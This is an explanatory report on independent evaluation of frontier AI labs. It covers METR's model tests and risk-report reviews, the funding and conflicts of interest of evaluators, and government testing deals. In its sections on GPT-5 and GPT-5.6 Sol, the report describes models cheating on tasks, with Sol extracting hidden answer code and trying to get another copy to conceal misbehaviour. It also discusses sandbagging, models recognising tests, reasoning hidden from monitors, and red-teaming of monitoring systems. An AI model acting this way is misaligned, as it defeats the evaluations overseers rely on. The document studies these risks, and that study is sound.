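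People routinely rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the client's records, partly because auditors apply established standards. AI risk has no comparable standards, as Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* shortly before METR published its terms. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a developer's training may have taught its models to do well on the available tests. Until researchers develop standards, an evaluator's verdict is largely a personal judgement, even if it is honest. Cotra concludes that researchers can develop them only if the evidence is public.

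Anthropic replies that some of this information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That can be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the risk under review. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise: giving the full report to boards and, in some cases, regulators. More people with authority would then see the evidence, but independent researchers still couldn't test the auditor's interpretation. Cotra's argument is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

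METR's terms bind only developers that have accepted them, and they do not automatically replace earlier agreements. Six days after METR published the terms, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers had started under an older arrangement and expected different terms in future.

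### Who should pay

Defenders of letting companies pay their own auditors argue that a respected firm has a reputation to protect, and the compliance review paper makes this argument for the Big Four. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the standard counterexample. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with a strong reputation, overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

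Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion on capital projects, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. Based on the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even the lower amount would pay for several level 2 audits or probably one continuous level 3 audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set eligibility rules, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

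Like the Gujarat scheme, this would remove the company's control over both selection and payment. But Gujarat's regulator could require plants to take part, while a developer could refuse to join a voluntary fund or leave after a critical report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, backed by laws that make developers liable for harm, though they admit that AI risks are difficult to insure. If contributions were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing power might contribute little.

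They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, which would give the developers' own industry body a role in setting up the review of those developers. To address this, they propose that the fund be managed independently. That should reduce the developers' influence over individual appointments, but the developers would still have influence if the fund needed their agreement to continue.

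METR avoids developer fees by relying on donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for research, risk assessments, incident investigations and other work. This makes METR much less likely to need a developer's money. But METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. That reliance affected how it designed the exercise, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

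METR also continued to help AI companies develop their safety policies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which means it could later review a policy it had advised on. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writes that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

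METR disclosed those social ties itself and describes accurate and impartial assessments as its highest priority. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but does not provide a replacement reviewer. Strict rules would be easier to apply if there were more qualified evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets one fairly clear minimum, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

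### Whether there are enough evaluators

Staff may be a tighter constraint than money. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a level 2 audit costs about $1 million, so $71 million would pay for around 70, but METR could not staff nearly that many. METR lists two model evaluations carried out with developers in 2026, down from six in 2025. It also took on larger risk assessments in 2026, so it did not necessarily do less work, but the drop suggests that an evaluator moving towards deeper reviews may have to cover fewer models.

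In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's six staff at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of resident examiners, and METR's staff would have to read a company's worth of internal reports while also designing their own tests. Krell expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach but to leave other areas unexamined.

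Even small teams can find problems that a company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in the year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. But these exercises had a narrow target, and finding several weaknesses in three weeks does little to show how many remain. A team of six can investigate usefully but cannot honestly certify the whole company.

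To ease the shortage, the compliance review paper proposes adding accountants and other specialists, who could check whether staff followed a procedure while the AI experts concentrated on technical questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes automating procedures where possible, reserving its most expensive levels for the greatest risks and creating an accreditation programme for new auditors. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. METR is also growing, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes and turning some contractors into full-time staff.

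*Frontier AI Auditing* recognises that rapid growth in auditing could lower the quality of reviews. New auditors will also need experience inside developers before they know where to look, and for now the developers decide who gets it.

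## Tests of single models before release

Evaluators have gained much of their experience from the simplest form of issue-by-issue review, in which they test one model shortly before launch with no promise that they will be invited to test the next. METR lists 12 model evaluations it carried out with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR uses this work to measure capabilities and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements".

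### GPT-4 in 2023

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In early 2023, OpenAI gave the team access to several early versions of GPT-4, but not the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). The team also never received the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that weaknesses in these areas had helped limit the earlier versions' ability to seek power.

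Testing an early version of a model without fine-tuning it can miss risky capabilities, because the model may fail at a task that it could do after a little extra training, and a later version may succeed without that training. OpenAI wrote that reliably judging GPT-4's risky capabilities would require testing the final version and fine-tuning it, but it released the model without waiting for those experiments.

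METR later asked people not to describe this work, or a similar test of Anthropic's Claude, as an audit or meaningful oversight. It said it had lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

By 2025 OpenAI had fixed one of these problems. It said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

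An evaluator with the right version can still get a misleading result. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or the developer might know a technique that makes it far more capable. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters METR could not observe. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results. METR also used another AI system to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this search helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely and turned up many cases of cheating on the tasks.

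METR concluded that modest further development of similar models was unlikely to lead to AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold or to a model acquiring resources and evading shutdown on its own. It considered further development because both dangers could arise inside a company before any release.

METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August and published the final one on 7 August, after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had redacted details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions or tone. Still, readers learned that OpenAI's assurances had eased METR's concerns, but not exactly what OpenAI had promised.

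METR was more open about its assumptions in November 2025, when it tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. This checklist of statements is still useful because it replaces a general reliance on the developer's honesty with specific claims that a later reviewer with more access could check.

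The November test also shows how little spare time a pre-release schedule leaves. METR received a first checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also searched 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sandbagging, but it called the sample very limited. Unlike in its GPT-5 evaluation, METR did not examine whether the model might sabotage work inside the company, partly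 because a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

### Reviewing the method for gpt-oss

Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss-120b because its weights are public. OpenAI planned to estimate the danger by fine-tuning the model for harmful biological and cyber tasks. Before running those experiments on gpt-oss-120b, it asked METR and other outsiders to review its methodology.

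METR (2025) questioned the researchers and worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its threat model also excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and published the result.

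METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted, including five of the urgent ones, and the sixth urgent one as partly addressed.

Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a higher score on it might have helped push a new model into OpenAI's "High" risk category. OpenAI added practice material with deliberate errors to the training data, which made the test more likely to show the model's full ability. It also retested its models on a corrected version, because the earlier version had overstated their performance.

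OpenAI never gave METR clear criteria for the High category. It first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could help improve the experiment, but it therefore did not know what result would have changed OpenAI's classification.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) came out on 5 August 2025, and METR published its review on 23 October. OpenAI received the advice in time to change the tests, but the public did not see METR's account until 11 weeks after the launch. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not alter its conclusions, but the comparison concerned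 the missing criteria, the one urgent matter that OpenAI had not fully resolved.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a failed measurement

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. METR (2026) still could not measure the model's capabilities reliably, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

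METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. When METR counted those attempts as failures, which is its usual practice, it estimated 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

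METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This was an informed judgement based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI itself had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) made the stronger claim that Sol fell short of High, the threshold below Critical.

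METR focused on capabilities and did not try to establish whether the model was aligned. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt behaviour, since OpenAI's monitoring might also catch worse behaviour. But if OpenAI detected less misbehaviour in a future model, that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

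| Model | Timing | What OpenAI provided | OpenAI's control over publication | Reported effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Early 2023 | Early versions, without fine-tuning | METR had no right to disclose its findings | None |
| GPT-5 | Interim report on 1 August 2025, final report on 7 August | The model, its reasoning and answers to the checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report, and METR redacted some details | None |
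| gpt-oss-120b | Release on 5 August 2025, METR's review on 23 October | A draft paper, a description of the data and o4-mini transcripts | OpenAI had to approve the review and had one passage removed | OpenAI changed its tests, and the release went ahead |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks in November 2025 | Two checkpoints, reasoning and assurances | OpenAI had to approve the report | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Report on 26 June 2026, the day of the launch | The final model, a railfree version, raw reasoning and answers about risk | OpenAI had to approve the report | None from METR's test |

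OpenAI showed METR much more in 2026 than in 2023 but kept legal control over publication. In the two latest tests, it could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it made no changes that it considered problematic. OpenAI appears to have kept to that understanding, but nothing obliged it to do so if the findings had been worse. METR warns readers not to treat these evaluations as "robust formal oversight", but defends the arrangement as a way to try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

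These tests had no effect on most releases, which fits OpenAI's description of their purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents them as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence. OpenAI did restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, but at the request of the US government. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed the models' capabilities to officials, who asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

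### Government testing agreements

By then, American officials had spent almost two years building standing relationships with developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs.

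These agreements settle some terms of review before any particular model is ready. They allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part. Developers often remove or reduce a model's safeguards for the tests, which lets officials see what it can do without them. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions no duty to submit every model or to delay a release until the results are in.

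The same announcement reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, but does not name the models or give results. The public can therefore tell that testing is fairly common, but not whether it found anything serious or whether a developer acted on the results. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in a commercial review, because a detailed account of a model's cyber or biological capabilities could help an attacker.

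Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 comes closer to a fixed trigger. It sets up a classified test of cyber capabilities. Officials ask participating developers to provide any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, with government agencies keeping the final decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

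CAISI can survive without a developer's fees or goodwill, but it depends on the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the centre had no permanent legal standing. Its previous director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government tester may thus be independent of the company and still face pressure to produce welcome findings.

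The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also has continuing relationships with developers, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes those with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information but is not legally binding. A similar memorandum with Google DeepMind, also voluntary, lasts 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*.

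Google DeepMind and UK AISI have promised joint publications under a separate research agreement, which UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes as building on their existing model testing. That promise does not commit either side to publish the results of testing a particular model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI much of the choice about what to report.

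### Too few evaluators or too little access?

Critics complained in 2024 that developers barely used outside evaluators before release. METR's list of evaluations supports this for that period, with none done with a developer between March 2023 and August 2024. Some later evaluations also came too late to publicly inform a launch decision. For example, Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and METR published its report on the model at the end of October.

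Counting only METR's work makes the neglect look worse than it was. In early 2024, Google gave outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in a post, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, that UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. OpenAI named five outside bodies it had worked with on o3: the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. By 2026, the criticism no longer applied to the leading American companies as a group, but it still applied to individual models and to what the public learned about them.

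Anthropic's defenders replied in 2024 that the field needed respected outside organisations able to do the work competently. METR partly agreed, saying it could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But it said developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise, especially for less demanding work such as commenting on a test plan or going through a checklist.

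Later events mostly support METR's account. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review the gpt-oss method and answered its assurance checklist, and neither task required a large new auditing profession. SecureBio had also wanted to test models for biological risks before release and needed developers to agree. A person familiar with METR's early work with Anthropic recalled that the company was overhauling its systems while trying to keep the test model running, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts. These practical obstacles explain some delays but not a general lack of access, since the same person thought sharing a model was easy once the systems were in place.

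Expertise has since become a more serious limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas METR now has to test systems that work for hours and look for ways to cheat. The result for Sol shows that access alone is not enough for a usable measurement.

Two proposals from the 2024 debate would make it easier to tell whether a test did not happen because the developer was reluctant or because the evaluator was overstretched. One would give at least one person at METR access to any model that ten people at a company could use, so that review would not have to wait for a planned release. METR separately suggested that, under a formal arrangement, it and the developer should say publicly when a test had not happened because METR lacked the staff.

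## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR tests models and, since October 2025, has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic added rules for such reviews to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### How review entered the policy

Before 2026, the policy's clearest promise of outside review was a roughly annual compliance review, which did not cover Anthropic's conclusions about risk. METR's first review of a risk report was a trial. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the policy might create later.

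Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, put risk reports on a regular schedule. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that under version 3.1 Anthropic must produce a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy also gained a section on external review, with rules on selecting reviewers, their timing and access, and what a review should contain (Anthropic, 2026).

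External review is required under much narrower conditions than the reports themselves. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent reviewer must examine a report only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". More generally, Anthropic undertook only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public review, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Tying review to redaction makes some sense, because outsiders can check a complete argument for themselves. But Anthropic judges whether its own redactions are significant, and it can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, so that there is nothing to redact.

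Anthropic selects the reviewers. Since version 3.2 of its policy, dated 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve that selection and request a review itself, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. This gives a body outside management a way to start a review, although the Trust may not be able to require one.

Anthropic can also change the rules in its policy. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Mowshowitz objects that version 3 depends on trust in Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months. At least one revision strengthened outside review by giving the Trust its new powers. But Anthropic's *Risk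 Report* (2026), published in August, also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to update thresholds as they learn more, but anyone comparing two reports has to check whether Anthropic applied the same standard in both.

### The pilot report, October 2025

The pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. Anthropic also thought it unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

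METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. On 20 August, a small METR team received a full draft with Anthropic's proposed redactions. Anthropic also shared a critique by its internal stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

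METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, then tried to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because employees who have not read the official answers cannot simply repeat them.

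The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while continuing to misbehave, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring it. METR asked for details, which a reviewer who could only read the finished text would have had little reason to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

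METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned aims without spelling them out in its reasoning, so their absence there was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests, and objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. These objections did not change METR's verdict, largely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

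An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues had been dropped. METR says Anthropic's revisions addressed many of them. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required, and made no changes. However, METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

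### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR a draft sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March and expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised one.

To write its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer would not have before a model's release.

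METR's first major objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models to recognise as artificial. METR therefore thought good behaviour in these tests meant little unless Anthropic also studied how often Opus 4.6 noticed it was being tested and how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own time-horizon work, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR agreed with three of Anthropic's four main claims but was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the tests.

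The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch dangerous new abilities.

Some of the exchange stayed private. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. In its updated review, METR marked two objections as resolved by private correspondence, which readers cannot check.

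After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one that had already been resolved in correspondence. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic did not describe the abilities needed for sabotage clearly enough for anyone to test whether a model had them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic did not use this veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's.

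### METR's test for redactions

In both sabotage reviews, METR also used the same four criteria to judge the cuts Anthropic had made to its own public report. These cuts are separate from anything Anthropic might remove from METR's review.

| Criterion | What METR judges | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The nature and extent of the cuts | Small cuts, each marked in place, mostly about training methods, data filtering and differences between models | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
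| Justification | Whether the stated reasons are right | Agreed that the cuts guarded against misuse or protected commercial information | Broadly agreed, but thought the one "public safety" cut also protected operational security |
| Balance | Whether the cuts weigh the company's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency | Reasonable | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
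| Materiality | Whether the missing text bears on METR's disagreements with the report | Two sets of details mattered to METR's assessment | The missing text had little influence on METR's conclusions |

Outside readers learn the most from whether a redaction is material, because a company can have a good reason to remove the passage on which its whole argument depends. In 2025, Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, and supported this with an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into training it. METR thought the estimate was important and recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared the estimate with METR, but did not publish the figure. METR agreed with withholding the figure but could not verify it directly, so readers still had to take Anthropic's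 word for it.

METR's criteria also apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. In March, METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had provided privately.

### Automated research, May 2026

This gap mattered more in METR's next review, which covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, the risk of its automating dangerous research in any field was very low. The section had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence. Such reliance would not trigger a rule that requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports.

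METR started its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Anthropic supplied an internal critique, some results from its monitoring for a speed-up in AI research, and the questions from its staff survey, the same 16-person survey that METR had criticised in March. Anthropic relied on the survey because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6.

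The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would be consistent with a true probability of 1% or 49%. METR also thought the wording might steer staff towards low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Its own experiments on programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

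Five of the 16 participants had first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers, and it corrected this when it revisited the survey with more detail. The episode modestly supports having the same evaluator review successive reports.

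METR also raised a broader objection. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but AI that dramatically sped up research might be dangerous even if people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR did not think Anthropic's report had demonstrated it.

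METR again wrote two versions. In the updated one, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, and so removed one significant issue and one minor one. It recommended that readers use the original, which is sensible because in the update it gave Anthropic credit for changes Anthropic had not yet made. METR promised a further review if the eventual changes materially affected its opinion. Its main criticisms appear in both versions. Neither covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

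### Misalignment, October 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report with less material than METR had a year earlier. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". The mistake about training pressure in 2025 had come to light through follow-up questions about a separate checklist, so a review of the report alone would be unlikely to find a similar one.

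Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes what appears to be this review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions. METR had written in March and May that it wanted to move away from vetoes, but Anthropic could still veto this review.

Some of METR's earlier concerns appear in the August report. One limitation Anthropic lists for the section is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also describes evaluations of its automated monitoring, which METR had recommended in 2025. Anthropic may have reached both points independently, but they are consistent with outside reviews influencing later reports as well as the drafts under review.

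The review came out on 20 October, nearly ten weeks after the report and more than three months after the reporting period ended on 15 July. In the meantime, according to its *Updates*, METR evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before that model's deployment in September. A review on this timetable can improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect most decisions about the models it covers.

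### Reviewing one chapter at a time

Outsiders have reviewed individual chapters of the August report. METR reviewed a second chapter, on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

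Dividing the work lets specialists review what they know. METR did not review the February report's sections on those weapons and acknowledged that it lacked expertise in them. SecureBio can fill that gap, but Anthropic has the right to approve SecureBio's whole text, including criticism that contains no dangerous detail.

Some claims depend on more than one chapter. In February, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields because it expected models to automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It did not investigate the claim deeply because that would have required knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity. A specialist in biological weapons would have lacked knowledge of AI research, so checking the claim properly would take both kinds of reviewer working together.

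The August report also disclosed a gap in an area that earlier reviewers had not been asked to examine. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web considered this more serious than the higher misalignment estimate, which had received most of the press coverage. The gap was still open when METR was reviewing other parts of the February report. A reviewer assigned to the weapons sections might still have missed it without system records or permission to test the filters in use.

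Samadi explains that each risk report must also include an overall assessment of risk and a judgement on whether the benefits justify it. This judgement is the part of the report closest to Anthropic's safety decision, but it is not in the chapters that METR and SecureBio reviewed. Anthropic could ask one more reviewer to read the whole report, check the assumptions that chapters share, and say whether the overall judgement follows from them.

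## METR's joint assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, METR set a four-week period, from 16 February to 16 March, and assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would act against the company's intentions. METR chose this subject itself, whereas its reviews of single models and risk reports examined something a company was about to release or had already written.

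The idea came from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to regularly assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR wrote that this work could use about $5 million in 2026.

### Why METR did not wait for a launch

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, points out that a company's staff often use a new model for months before customers can. A test just before launch therefore comes after much of the risk that METR wanted to study. Such a test also covers only the model, although the harm an agent could do inside a company depends on what the company lets it access and how well it monitors the agent. Rob Wiblin adds in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that this omission mattered less when models were too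 unreliable to carry out a harmful plan.

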